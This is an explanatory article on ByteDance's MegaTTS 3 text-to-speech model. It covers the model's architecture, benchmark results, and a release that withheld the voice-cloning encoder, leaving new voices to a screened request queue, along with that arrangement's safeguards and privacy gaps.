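# MegaTTS 3: ByteDance's open text-to-speech model released without its voice-cloning encoder

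## What is MegaTTS 3, and which part of it copies a voice?

MegaTTS 3 is a text-to-speech (TTS) model, which turns text into spoken audio. It works in Chinese and English and can read any text aloud in a new speaker's voice, given a few seconds of that person's speech. Researchers at Zhejiang University, ByteDance (the Chinese company that created TikTok) and Inner Mongolia University developed it. In March 2025, ByteDance released the code and most of the trained weights, but not the component that prepares a new recording for the model, so users could not copy a voice of their choosing with the released files alone.

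This ability is usually called zero-shot voice cloning. In fine-tuning, an older way to give a TTS system a new voice, developers collect recordings of the person, often several minutes' worth, and train the model further on them. Zero-shot cloning skips that training and leaves the user very little to do. The user supplies one short recording, the reference clip, and the model imitates the voice straight away, even though its training data didn't include the speaker. In January 2026, the software developer Simon Willison described a free browser demo of a later model, Qwen3-TTS, whose cloning page has one box for the clip and another for its transcript.

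*MegaTTS 3* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists films, games and podcasts among the uses of such a system. The same ability can also do harm, because someone can use a cloned voice to say things its owner never said, and people still treat a familiar voice on the telephone as proof of who is calling. The paper's ethics statement acknowledges the risk of malicious cloning. The countermeasures it names include a detector for fake audio, watermarks, ways to verify synthetic speech and licence restrictions, but not withholding a component.

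The paper appeared on 26 February 2025 and at first called the system S-DiT, after the "sparse alignment" and "diffusion transformer" in its title. The name MegaTTS 3 came with the code. ByteDance's *MegaTTS 3* (2025), the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, dates from 20 March and lists 22 March as the release date. By 28 March the paper used the new name too. The "3" makes sense because seven of the fourteen authors, including the first author Ziyue Jiang, had also worked on both earlier Mega-TTS models.

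### The two earlier models

A recording of speech carries words, timbre (the quality that makes a voice recognisable) and prosody (pitch, loudness and timing). *Mega-TTS* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first MegaTTS model, which was designed to keep timbre and prosody separate. One encoder took a recording of the speaker and averaged its output over time to produce the timbre vector, a single list of numbers representing the whole voice. A second encoder reduced the prosody of each phoneme (a unit of speech sound) to one of 2,048 codes. A language model learned to continue the sequence of codes, so that the output kept the speaker's rhythmic habits as well as the timbre.

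To test whether the timbre vector held the voice, the team shuffled vectors between recordings, rebuilt the speech, and scored how closely each result matched the speaker whose vector it used. The similarity score was 0.941 with prosody codes of the chosen size, but dropped to about 0.71 with much smaller or much larger codes. The separation worked, but it depended on carefully tuning the code size.

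The training data was 20,000 hours of English and Chinese speech from two public collections, GigaSpeech and WenetSpeech. Because these collections do not label their speakers, the team ran software that detects who is speaking when, and threw out clips where its results were uncertain or where people talked over each other. The resulting model still imitated speakers with very heavy accents poorly.

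A single average cannot capture how a person's timbre changes from one sound to the next. A month later, *Mega-TTS 2* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with a timbre encoder that accepts several recordings at once. The encoder joins them end to end, shortens the result sixteenfold and keeps it as a sequence instead of averaging it. For each phoneme of the new text, an attention mechanism then finds the most relevant moments in the recordings. Prosody remained a separate stream of codes.

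This model could use up to 300 seconds of reference speech. Similarity rose from 0.905 with ten seconds to 0.932 with 300, close to the 0.934 of a comparison model that the team had fine-tuned on the same amount of speech. Lengthening only the timbre reference produced nearly all of the gain (0.930), while lengthening only the prosody reference barely raised the score (0.908), so the score seems to measure mostly timbre. This model was trained on Libri-Light, 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, and spoke only English.

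Each 2023 paper links to a page of audio samples, but neither links to code or weights. Both mention licence terms against misuse, which suggests a release may have been intended, and the second also mentions a plan to watermark the output. Withholding code and models was common in the field. The Mega-TTS 2 team wanted to compare its model with three leading systems, VALL-E, NaturalSpeech 2 and Voicebox, but their developers had published neither source code nor trained models. The team tried to rebuild all three and succeeded only with VALL-E.

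In a side experiment, the Mega-TTS 2 team replaced the model's prosody codes and language model with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses data into fewer numbers and restores it, and a diffusion model, which generates data by refining random noise. With a ten-second reference clip, the similarity score hardly changed (0.907 against 0.905). MegaTTS 3 applies a similar pairing to the entire sound and has no separate timbre encoder.

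### WaveVAE, step by step

WaveVAE is the autoencoder in MegaTTS 3. Its encoder takes in a sound wave, stored as a long row of samples that each record the strength of the signal at one instant, and shortens it to 25 frames per second, with 32 numbers in each frame. These numbers, called latents, are a compressed representation of the audio, and the rest of the model works on them instead of the sound wave. The decoder turns latents back into sound. It stretches the frames out again and passes them through a network modelled on HiFi-GAN, an established generator of sound waves. Jiang and colleagues write the latents of a recording s as z = E(s) and the restored sound as D(z) = D(E(s)).

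At the paper's rate of 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), a ten-second reference clip holds 160,000 samples. The encoder produces one frame for every 640 samples, or every 40 milliseconds, which makes 250 frames. Each frame contains 32 numbers, so the clip becomes 8,000 numbers, a twentieth of the original count. The drop to 250 positions probably matters more than the drop to 8,000 numbers, because the transformer that generates the speech compares every position in a sequence with every other, and that computation grows steeply with length. The version described on ByteDance's GitHub page starts from 24 kHz audio and also produces 25 frames per second, so each of its frames covers 960 samples.

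The team trained the two halves together with a loss, a number that training pushes down, made of three terms:

L = L_rec + L_KL + L_adv

The reconstruction term, L_rec, measures the squared difference between the spectrograms of the restored and original speech. A spectrogram shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. This term preserves the words and the voice, but a squared-error loss used alone favours an average of the plausible outputs, which tends to sound muffled.

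The adversarial term, L_adv, counteracts the muffling. Additional networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish real recordings from restored ones, and the loss falls when they classify restored audio as real. WaveVAE has three kinds: one examines the wave at regular intervals of different lengths, another examines it at several time scales, and the third examines spectrograms at several resolutions. The discriminators run only during training.

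The Kullback–Leibler term, L_KL, penalizes latents whose distribution departs from a standard bell curve. For each latent number, a variational encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and in the standard form the term equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero for a standard bell curve. This helps the generator in MegaTTS 3, which has to turn bell-curve noise into latents, by keeping the latents from scattering across a wide, irregular range. Too large a weight on the term would erase detail, and Jiang and colleagues set it to only 0.001. Training ran for two million steps on eight graphics processors. Each step used 320 clips of 72,000 samples, about 24 minutes of speech at 16 kHz.

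The team compared WaveVAE with four audio codecs, which also compress sound and restore it, to test how much of the sound is preserved. EnCodec is an early and influential neural codec, and DAC aims at high fidelity. WavTokenizer and X-codec2 compress speech much more heavily. Some of the team also worked on WavTokenizer, and WaveVAE's encoder follows its design.

| Compressor | Units per second | PESQ | STOI | ViSQOL | MCD (lower is better) | UTMOS |
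|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 600 | 3.16 | 0.94 | 4.31 | 1.63 | 3.07 |
| DAC | 450 | 4.13 | 0.97 | 4.68 | 1.05 | 4.01 |
| WavTokenizer | 75 | 2.55 | 0.88 | 3.83 | 1.99 | 4.07 |
| X-codec2 | 50 | 3.03 | 0.91 | 4.12 | 1.72 | 4.13 |
| WaveVAE | 25 | 3.84 | 0.96 | 4.71 | 1.03 | 4.10 |

PESQ and ViSQOL estimate how a listener would rate the restored audio's quality compared with the original. STOI estimates how intelligible it is, MCD measures spectral distortion, and UTMOS predicts a listener's rating without using the original. WaveVAE ranks second on PESQ, STOI and UTMOS, and first on ViSQOL and MCD, where its lead over DAC is tiny. DAC is clearly ahead on PESQ.

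The units-per-second column makes WaveVAE look somewhat more compact than it is. A unit in the four codecs is a discrete token, one entry from a fixed list, whereas in WaveVAE it is a frame of 32 continuous numbers. EnCodec's 600 tokens per second, at 10 bits each, come to 6 kilobits per second. WaveVAE's 800 numbers per second would take 12.8 kilobits per second if stored at 16 bits each. So WaveVAE gives the generator a much shorter sequence to handle, but it does not obviously store less information.

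A TTS model's compressor has to reconstruct audio well and encode it as latents that the generator can learn to produce. Jiang and colleagues tested the second requirement by training MegaTTS 3 on latents from EnCodec and from DAC in place of WaveVAE's. Speaker similarity, an automatic score from -1 to 1 of how closely the generated voice matches the reference clip, was 0.71 with WaveVAE, 0.64 with DAC and 0.56 with EnCodec. (The 2023 papers used a different speaker-recognition model, so the 0.9s above are not comparable.) The word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong in the generated audio, was 1.82% with WaveVAE, 1.93% with DAC and 2.24% with EnCodec.

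The team credits WaveVAE's compact latents for the closer likeness. That seems plausible, at least compared with DAC, which restores speech about as well but gave a noticeably weaker likeness. However, the three kinds of latents differ in more than length, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. It does show that the choice of compressor affects the likeness of the cloned voice far more than it affects the clarity of the words.

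### Why a new voice needs the encoder

When MegaTTS 3 clones a voice, the encoder turns the reference clip into latents. The transformer takes these and the phonemes of the new text, and generates new latents to match. The decoder then turns the new latents into sound.

Strictly speaking, the transformer imitates the voice. Jiang and colleagues say it takes an average pronunciation from the phonemes, and everything particular to the speaker, such as timbre, accent and prosody, from the clip's latents. The encoder makes those latents, and nothing else in the input describes the speaker, so copying a new voice requires the encoder.

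Playback needs only the decoder, because the transformer's output already consists of latents. Someone with the transformer, the decoder and a stored file of speaker A's latents can generate as many sentences in A's voice as they like, because the encoder has already processed A's recording. They cannot do the same for speaker B with only a recording, because the transformer works on frames of 32 numbers and cannot take a sound wave as input. Latents from some other codec would not help either, because in the swap test the team had to train the model on each codec's latents before it could use them.

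ByteDance released the decoder but withheld the encoder "for security issues". To generate speech in speaker A's voice, users following ByteDance's instructions place A.wav, the reference clip, alongside A.npy, the latents that ByteDance has computed from it.

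## How does MegaTTS 3 generate speech, and how well does it perform?

To pronounce every word of a text, a TTS model must match each phoneme to the right stretch of audio. This matching is called alignment. The latents of the reference clip determine whose voice MegaTTS 3 imitates, but not the alignment of the new audio.

### The alignment problem

Some models, such as E2 TTS and F5-TTS (both from 2024), learn to align text with speech on their own, through the transformer's attention mechanism. Their speech can sound fluent, but they tend to slur or skip words in hard sentences. Users also can't lengthen a single sound, only speed up or slow down the whole sentence.

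Voicebox, from Meta, and NaturalSpeech 3, from Microsoft, use forced alignment instead. An alignment program marks which stretch of each training recording belongs to each phoneme, and a duration predictor supplies these boundaries for new text. Words go missing less often, but the speech sounds less natural because the model has to follow the boundaries it is given. Any mistake by the duration predictor also appears in the audio.

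MegaTTS 3 uses sparse alignment, which gives the model one position marker per phoneme and leaves the exact boundaries open. Jiang and colleagues illustrate it with three phonemes that last 2, 2 and 3 frames:

- Durations: [2, 2, 3]
- Forced alignment: [p1, p1, p2, p2, p3, p3, p3]
- Sparse alignment: [M, p1, p2, M, M, M, p3]

M stands for an empty placeholder. Here the markers for p1 and p2 are adjacent, so the boundary between them is fixed, but the boundary between p2 and p3 could fall anywhere in the three empty frames. The training code places each marker in a random frame of its phoneme, so the model cannot treat a marker as the start or end of a sound.

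Sparse alignment still depends on forced alignment, because the team needs the full durations before it can make the alignment sparse. An external alignment program supplies these durations, and a duration predictor estimates them for new text. Convolution layers then shorten the sequence of markers to the length of the latent sequence, and the model attaches the result to the latents frame by frame. In attention maps from a version with 1.4 billion parameters, the middle layers of the transformer appear to match text to sound in detail. The lower layers extract features, and the upper layers refine the latents.

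The markers also let users control timing. Multiplying all their positions by a constant stretches or compresses a sentence, and moving one phoneme's marker changes the length of that sound alone. The evidence is a case study of one sentence.

### From noise to latents

The generator is a diffusion transformer with 24 layers and 339 million parameters, built from the same blocks as Meta's Llama language models. Unlike a language model, it produces all the frames of the new speech together.

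For each training example, the team splits a recording's latents into a prompt region, which takes up a random share between 10% and 90%, and a target region. The model receives the prompt's latents and the phonemes and fills in the target, and the loss covers only the target region. Voice cloning works the same way, with the reference clip's latents as the prompt and the new speech as the target.

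The filling-in starts from random noise and follows a method called rectified flow. Call the noise Z₀ and the true latents Z₁, and let t run from 0 to 1. A straight line joins the two:

Z_t = (1 − t)Z₀ + tZ₁

Anything moving along this line has the constant velocity Z₁ − Z₀. The transformer learns a function v that estimates the velocity from the current point and the time, by minimising the average of

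‖(Z₁ − Z₀) − v(Z_t, t)‖²

over many recordings, noise samples and values of t. To generate speech, the system draws fresh noise and follows the equation dZ_t = v(Z_t, t) dt, which in words means that the latents change at each moment in the direction and at the speed that v gives. In practice it takes 25 equal steps, each adding a twenty-fifth of the current velocity.

The learned paths bend because the same noisy point could lead to many different recordings, and the velocity v averages over them. Following a bent path takes several steps, while a perfectly straight one would take only one. To reduce the number of steps, the team used a distillation method called piecewise rectified flow, in which a student model learns from the trained model. The method divides the time from 0 to 1 into several windows. For a randomly chosen window, the trained model computes where a noisy sample would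 be at the window's end, and the student learns the constant velocity that leads straight there. The original model took 800,000 training steps, and distillation took 200,000 more.

The student needs 8 steps instead of 25, and its quality is almost the same. Similarity falls from 0.71 to 0.70, and the word error rate rises from 1.82% to 1.86%. Distillation cuts the number of steps by 68%, but it cuts the time needed to generate one second of audio on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor by only 34%, from 0.188 to 0.124 seconds. If every step takes the same time, about 0.094 seconds of the running time doesn't depend on the number of steps. That is three quarters of the faster model's total, so removing more steps would save little.

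The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model distilled to four steps. Distillation left its word error rate almost unchanged and lowered its similarity score by about 0.01, the same loss that MegaTTS 3 has at eight steps.

### Guidance scales and accent

Left to itself, the model follows the text and the reference clip too loosely. Classifier-free guidance, a standard remedy in diffusion models, compares a prediction made with the condition to one made without it and exaggerates the difference. MegaTTS 3 has two conditions, the phonemes p and the reference latents z_prompt, and a separate guidance scale for each:

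ĝ = g(z_t, ∅, ∅) + α_txt [g(z_t, p, ∅) − g(z_t, ∅, ∅)] + α_spk [g(z_t, p, z_prompt) − g(z_t, p, ∅)]

Here g is the model's prediction, z_t is the partly formed speech and ∅ marks a missing condition. The first bracket is the text's effect on the prediction, and the second is the speaker's additional effect. With both scales at 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction. To train the model to make all three predictions, the team hid the reference latents in 10% of training examples and also hid the phonemes in half of those.

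The text scale, α_txt, also controls accent. A prediction from phonemes alone reflects the average pronunciation in the training data, so a higher text scale moves the speech towards that average and away from the speaker's accent. Jiang and colleagues held the speaker scale at 2.5 and raised the text scale from 1.0 to 6.0. The speech contained mispronunciations and distortion between 1.0 and 1.5, had the speaker's accent between 1.5 and 2.5, and approached standard pronunciation above 4.0.

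For ordinary cloning, the team set the text scale to 2.5 and the speaker scale to 3.5. In the accent experiments, it set them to 1.5 and 6.5 for accented English, and to 5.0 and 2.0 for standard English. Because both scales changed at once in those experiments, only the preliminary run isolates the effect of the text scale.

The team compared MegaTTS 3 with CTA-TTS, a system that needs accent labels. They trained CTA-TTS on L2-ARCTIC, a collection of English recordings by speakers of Hindi, Korean and other languages, while MegaTTS 3 had no accent labels and cloned the voices zero-shot. Listeners rated accent similarity at 3.84 out of 5 for MegaTTS 3, 3.72 for CTA-TTS and 4.03 for real recordings. They also preferred MegaTTS 3's audio by 0.60 points. When sorting samples into "standard" and "accented", they identified the intended category more reliably with MegaTTS 3.

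ByteDance offers the same control in its released software, as p_w for the text and t_w for the speaker. It recommends a p_w of about 1.0 to keep an accent. That value would have distorted speech in the paper's model, but the team warns that the best values differ between models. In cross-lingual speech, for example, a user can have an English speaker's cloned voice read Chinese and choose how strong the accent should be.

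### Benchmark results in early 2025

The main test used LibriSpeech test-clean, a set of clearly read English audiobook passages. The team ran F5-TTS and CosyVoice, an open model from Alibaba, with their official code, and got NaturalSpeech 3 and Voicebox samples from those models' developers. The preference column gives the CMOS, listeners' average preference for each model relative to MegaTTS 3.

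| System | Speaker similarity | WER | Preference (CMOS) | Similarity rated by listeners (1–5) | Seconds per second of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.68 | 1.94% | +0.12 | 3.92 | – |
| Voicebox | 0.64 | 2.03% | −0.20 | 3.81 | 0.340 |
| CosyVoice | 0.62 | 2.24% | −0.18 | 3.93 | 1.375 |
| NaturalSpeech 3 | 0.67 | 1.81% | −0.10 | 3.95 | 0.296 |
| F5-TTS | 0.66 | 1.96% | −0.12 | 3.96 | 0.307 |
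| MegaTTS 3 | 0.71 | 1.82% | 0.00 | 3.98 | 0.188 |
| MegaTTS 3, 8 steps | 0.70 | 1.86% | −0.03 | 3.96 | 0.124 |

MegaTTS 3 has the highest automatic similarity score. On word errors, it is level with NaturalSpeech 3, which was trained on the same data, and slightly ahead of F5-TTS, which was trained on more. It beats the real recordings on both measures, so the test can barely distinguish between good systems. Its similarity score is 0.71, while the speaker's own voice reading another passage gets 0.68, so the score probably also reflects details of the particular clip, such as the room or the microphone.

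For the listening tests, the team picked 40 samples per dataset and had at least 10 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, hear each one. For the preference score, listeners compared two systems' versions and rated the difference from 0 (none) through 1 (slight) to 3 (very large). The team told listeners to focus on clarity, naturalness and high-frequency detail. It also mixed in clips of known quality to catch inattentive listeners and repeated some clips to check whether each listener's ratings were consistent.

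Listeners preferred MegaTTS 3 to F5-TTS by only 0.12 points, about an eighth of what the rating scale counts as a "slight" difference, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. On the related LibriSpeech-PC set, MegaTTS 3 also scored better than F5-TTS, with a similarity of 0.70 against 0.66 and a word error rate of 2.31% against 2.42%.

### What sparse alignment contributes

Jiang and colleagues changed one component of MegaTTS 3 at a time to test whether sparse alignment improves its performance. Comparisons between whole systems cannot show this because the systems also differ in training data, compressor and many other respects.

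| Version | Speaker similarity | WER | Preference (CMOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model with sparse alignment | 0.71 | 1.82% | 0.00 |
| Forced alignment | 0.70 | 1.80% | −0.17 |
| No alignment | 0.67 | 2.14% | −0.12 |
| One shared guidance scale | 0.68 | 1.79% | −0.02 |
| No guidance | 0.43 | 6.85% | −0.56 |

Sparse alignment has a slightly higher word error rate than forced alignment, but listeners preferred its naturalness by 0.17. Compared with no alignment, it produces fewer word errors and a closer voice likeness, and listeners preferred it by 0.12. These effects are modest, but they fit the team's claim that sparse alignment combines the clarity of forced alignment with the naturalness of no alignment. Guidance matters far more than the choice of alignment. Splitting guidance into two scales mainly adds control over accent and makes the likeness slightly closer.

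Automatic measures of prosody support the claim about naturalness. Gross pitch error, the share of voiced frames whose pitch is far from the real recording's, was 0.31 with sparse alignment and 0.44 with forced alignment. NaturalSpeech 3 also scored 0.44. The comparison leaves out F5-TTS and the version of MegaTTS 3 with no alignment, so it doesn't show whether the markers reduce expressiveness. Users of the public model may not get the benefit of sparse alignment, because ByteDance describes the published weights as a "forced-align version".

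### Long texts, hard sentences and larger models

Audiobook passages are easy to read, and the case for alignment depends on results for difficult text. To test long text, the team generated 400 samples from ten sentences of more than 50 words, using the voices of the LibriSpeech speakers. MegaTTS 3's word error rate was 2.39%, up from 1.82% on the usual short texts. CosyVoice's rose from 2.24% to 5.52%, and that of VoiceCraft, another open model, rose from 4.07% to 12.81%. Both of those models generate speech at least partly piece by piece, so early mistakes can build up. The test did not include F5-TTS, which does not generate speech this way.

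It did take part in the test on hard sentences, a set of 100 difficult text patterns from earlier research:

| Model | Words skipped | Words replaced | Words added | Total WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaTTS 3 | 2.07% | 1.80% | 0.08% | 3.95% |
| F5-TTS | 2.28% | 1.78% | 0.22% | 4.28% |
| E2 TTS | 4.75% | 3.65% | 0.09% | 8.49% |

Skipped words make up more than half of E2 TTS's errors, as one would expect of a model without alignment. But F5-TTS has no explicit alignment either, and it scores within a third of a percentage point of MegaTTS 3. The test included no system with forced alignment, although forced alignment should help most on hard sentences. The evidence for sparse alignment is therefore weaker on difficult text than on naturalness.

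The team also trained larger versions on up to 600,000 hours of Chinese and English speech, mostly audiobook recordings from YouTube and podcast sites. It tested them on 400 samples from varied sources, including noisy recordings, emotional speech, films and animations. With the model fixed at 0.5 billion parameters, increasing the training data from 2,000 to 600,000 hours improved similarity from 0.52 to 0.66 and cut the word error rate from 4.27% to 2.10%. Similarity had already reached 0.63 at 40,000 hours.

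Model size then made a further difference to the likeness:

| Parameters | Speaker similarity | WER |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.66 | 2.10% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.72 | 1.98% |
| 7 billion | 0.74 | 1.90% |

WaveVAE stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the transformer. The first tripling of its size brought three quarters of the gain in similarity. The team did not test outside systems on this set, so the absolute scores are hard to compare with those of other models.

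### Comparisons with newer systems

Newer text-to-speech models have appeared since early 2025, and their developers include MegaTTS 3 in comparisons. *VoxCPM* (2025) and the *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026), which describe two generations of an open Chinese model, give identical figures for MegaTTS 3 on Seed-TTS-eval, ByteDance's voice-cloning benchmark. For Chinese, the benchmark counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. The table shows selected results from the 2026 report.

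| Model | English WER | English similarity | Chinese character error rate | Chinese similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaTTS 3 | 2.79% | 0.771 | 1.52% | 0.790 |
| F5-TTS | 2.00% | 0.670 | 1.53% | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.23% | 0.717 | 1.22% | 0.770 |
| Fish Audio S2 | 0.99% | – | 0.54% | – |
| VoxCPM2 | 1.84% | 0.753 | 0.97% | 0.795 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 1.50% | 0.786 | 1.09% | 0.818 |

The MegaTTS 3 figures are probably ByteDance's own. The VoxCPM team got its comparison figures by running official code or from the original publications, but didn't mark which. ByteDance's project description (copied on PyPI, the public index of Python software) advertises results on the same test sets. The figures may also describe the released version rather than the model in the paper.

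On this benchmark MegaTTS 3 no longer looks strong on clarity. Of the 28 other entries in the 2026 table, 23 have a lower English word error rate, including F5-TTS, which had trailed it on LibriSpeech. Its voice similarity has held up much better. Only the larger version of LongCat-AudioDiT, another diffusion model that works on latents, has a higher English similarity score. *LongCat-AudioDiT* (2026) gives 0.786 for that version, which has 3.5 billion parameters, and 0.762 for the one with a billion.

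This lead in likeness may not hold under a different scoring model. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) scored systems with two speaker-recognition models and found that the two often ranked them differently. MegaTTS 3's LibriSpeech likeness scores all come from one of them, WavLM. The paper also found that pushing error rates down aggressively made speech less natural and expressive, so the newer models' lower error rates do not necessarily mean that they sound better.

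On LibriSpeech the gap is narrower. The *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (November 2026) lists word error rates of 1.57% for a version of OmniVoice and 1.74% for VoxCPM, and a top similarity of 0.736 for VoxMel. MegaTTS 3's own figures were 1.82% and 0.71. On LibriSpeech-PC, *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) reports a word error rate of 1.47% for an improved way of running ZipVoice, a small open model, against the 2.31% that MegaTTS 3's developers had measured. Both comparisons use measurements from different teams, and details such as the choice of reference clips may differ.

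Independent testing would give a clearer picture of MegaTTS 3's performance, but the largest recent effort did not include it. *RVCBench* (Liao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice-cloning models on 225 speakers and found that background noise in the reference clip and compression of the output could sharply degrade the results. The paper gives no reason for omitting MegaTTS 3, but the withheld encoder would have been an obstacle.

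## What did ByteDance release, and what did it hold back?

ByteDance released enough of MegaTTS 3 for anyone to run it on their own computer, using voices that ByteDance had already processed. It published the code, five sets of trained weights and a web demo. It held back only one part of the speech-generation system, the trained weights of WaveVAE's encoder.

### The published files

The weights are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demos. The download page, ByteDance's *MegaTTS3*, has 4.27 GB of files in five folders, one for each component with released weights. The parameter counts below come from m0_74196153's *MegaTTS3 on Ascend NPU*, a developer's notes on adapting the model to Huawei's processors. For the decoder, the table gives the size of ByteDance's file instead.

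| Component | Task | Size | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | Generates latents for the new speech | 459 million parameters | Code and weights |
| Duration predictor | Estimates how long each phoneme lasts | 67 million parameters | Code and weights |
| Aligner | Finds the phonemes in the reference clip | 53 million parameters | Code and weights |
| Text-to-phoneme model | Converts written text to phonemes | About 500 million parameters | Code and weights |
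| WaveVAE decoder | Turns latents into sound | 905 MB | Code and weights |
| WaveVAE encoder | Turns a recording into latents | – | Code only |

ByteDance published the encoder's code, which defines the network's structure. But the code cannot clone a voice without the weights, the numbers the network learned in training. An untrained encoder would produce latents that the transformer cannot use.

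Some of the supporting models are useful on their own. The text-to-phoneme model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. In the project's README, Jiang and colleagues suggest using the aligner to clean up large speech collections, because a clip it fails to align is probably noisy. The whole system also runs without a graphics card, although generating a clip in ten steps may take about 30 seconds.

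The web demo has the same restriction as the download. ByteDance asks visitors to upload a recording and its latent file. It could have run the encoder on the demo's server, which would have let the public clone voices without giving them access to the encoder's weights.

### The stated reason

Jiang and colleagues write on the Hugging Face model card that they are withholding the encoder's weights "for security issues", and ByteDance's public explanation goes no further. Elsewhere on the card, "security issue" means a software flaw that users should report to ByteDance's security team. Here it more likely means the misuse of cloned voices, since the paper warns of malicious cloning and ByteDance checks submitted voices for "safety issues". In the Hugging Face discussion *the .npy latent file*, yuanjv asked where to get a latent file, and ByteDance replied only that the instructions were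 in the model card.

The earliest README probably did not contain the security notice. A package uploaded to PyPI on 1 April (PyPI, 2025) includes a copy of the README with an invitation to submit voice samples but no security notice. That text may be older than the upload. The README on GitHub had the notice by 7 April. The copy in ByteDance's *MegaTTS3 Demo* has both the notice and the same feature list as the PyPI copy, so ByteDance seems to have added the notice first and revised the list later.

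An undated early model card, preserved in ByteDance's *Update README.md*, contains the notice and dates from when the web demo was still "coming soon". The best available estimate is therefore that ByteDance added the notice to the README between the release on 22 March and 7 April. Users had noticed the missing cloning feature by 30 March, when Bowen (2025) mentioned discussion of it in *ByteDance MegaTTS3 LOCAL Test & Install (Works On CPU!)*. The encoder's weights were probably absent from the start, because users who had them would not have needed to send in samples.

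### How to get a latent file for a new voice

The official procedure has four steps:

1. The user saves a clip of less than 24 seconds as a .wav file and uploads it to a shared Google Drive folder, which ByteDance calls the voice request queue.
2. ByteDance checks that the voice is "free from safety issues".
3. If the voice passes, ByteDance runs the clip through its encoder and puts the resulting latent file in another Google Drive folder "as soon as possible".
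4. The user downloads the latent file, places it next to the recording and runs the model.

The software needs the recording as well as the latents because the aligner uses it to work out which phonemes the speaker pronounced and when.

ByteDance does not make clear who could use the queue. In the notice, it offers the queue for "academic datasets requiring evaluation", but in the README's list of features it invites users in general to submit a sample. It also does not explain the safety check, including whether submitters had to show that the speaker had consented or whether ByteDance compared the clips with the voices of well-known people. It does not give waiting times or the number of requests it refused.

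The procedure also raises a privacy problem. Finished latent files go in the folder that the README links to for all users, and according to Jiang and colleagues, that folder also contains the recordings. Anyone with the link could therefore have had access to the voice of a speaker who had agreed to let one research group clone it.

ByteDance's check also covers only the voice, and it happens before the user has chosen any text. After the download, the user can generate any sentences on their own computer, where ByteDance cannot see them. The check could stop someone from obtaining a politician's voice, for example, but not from misusing a voice that had passed.

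### How the released model differs from the paper's

The downloadable model is not the one that Jiang and colleagues tested in the paper's main experiments.

| | Model in the main experiments | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Sparse | Forced |
| Transformer size | 339 million parameters | About 450 million parameters |
| Audio sampling rate | 16 kHz | 24 kHz |
| Languages | English | Chinese and English |
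| Training data | Libri-Light, 60,000 hours | Not stated |
| Control over the length of single sounds | Shown in a case study | "Coming soon" as of April 2025 |

The most important difference is that the release is a "forced-align version", so it lacks the paper's main innovation, sparse alignment, and probably some of its naturalness. On a separate 2.2-hour subset of LibriSpeech, Jiang and colleagues again measured worse prosody with forced alignment, with a gross pitch error of 0.42 against 0.34 for sparse alignment. They also report that when the duration predictor performs poorly, the sparse version still sounds natural while the forced version fails. They support this with audio samples but no measured error rate.

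Other changes may make the released model better than the paper's. Its 24 kHz sampling rate can capture frequencies up to 12 kHz, compared with 8 kHz for the paper's model, so the sound can be brighter and more detailed. The repository includes additional models that, according to ByteDance, improve stability and cloning. The released transformer is about a third larger, but it is unclear where the extra parameters are, because m0_74196153 lists the same 24 layers, 16 attention heads and width of 1,024 as the paper.

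The released model is closest to the paper's bilingual 0.5-billion-parameter model from the scaling experiments, but ByteDance does not say whether the released weights came from those experiments.

Users therefore can't assume that the paper's LibriSpeech scores apply to the model they download. ByteDance published its Seed-TTS-eval results with the release, so those are probably a better guide.

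### Which of the paper's safeguards appeared?

Jiang and colleagues were firmer about some of the countermeasures in the paper's ethics statement than others. They promised the licence restrictions and planned the watermarks and verification methods, but would only "consider" a detector.

ByteDance released MegaTTS 3 under Apache-2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the software if they keep the required notices. SourcePulse's *MegaTTS3 by bytedance* notes that the licence also permits commercial use. ByteDance describes the project as "primarily intended for academic purposes", but the licence doesn't enforce this. It also has no rule against impersonation, though using the model to impersonate someone may be illegal. Apache-2.0 is irrevocable, so ByteDance could attach stricter terms to a later version but could not withdraw the rights it had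 already granted to people who follow the licence.

There is no sign of the technical measures either. The demo's published inference code has no file named for watermarking or detection, and its ByteDance utility folders cover only audio, text and common functions. None of the five folders of weights is for a detector. File names cannot rule out a hidden watermark, but the README does not mention one, and outsiders would need a tool to read it. ByteDance may have built a detector for its own use, but the public release gave no one else a way to identify MegaTTS 3's output.

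The release therefore relied on withholding the encoder and checking submitted voices, both of which control which voices a user can obtain. The measures in the ethics statement would mostly have helped after someone had generated audio, by making it easier to recognise or giving ByteDance grounds to object. Those measures were still needed even with the encoder withheld, because people could misuse the voices ByteDance had processed.

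### What the queue meant for outside researchers

A researcher who wanted to test MegaTTS 3 through official channels could generate any text, but depended on ByteDance for every new voice.

Relying on ByteDance for latent files is a small obstacle for a test with a few speakers but a large one for a test that alters the reference clips. The encoder has to process a clip again whenever a tester adds noise to it, shortens it or compresses it. Testing each of the 225 speakers in the RVCBench benchmark with one clean clip and four levels of background noise would take 1,125 latent files.

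The safety check could also bias the results. If ByteDance refused the voices of celebrities and politicians, who are obvious targets for impersonation, researchers could not measure how convincingly the model imitates them. Because ByteDance did not publish its criteria, researchers could not tell in advance which voices their sample would lack.

In the notice, ByteDance promised to release latents for some common TTS benchmarks "in the coming days". These would have let others repeat standard tests without using the queue, but only on the standard clips. After the demo opened, the model card still had the same sentence and listed no completed benchmarks.

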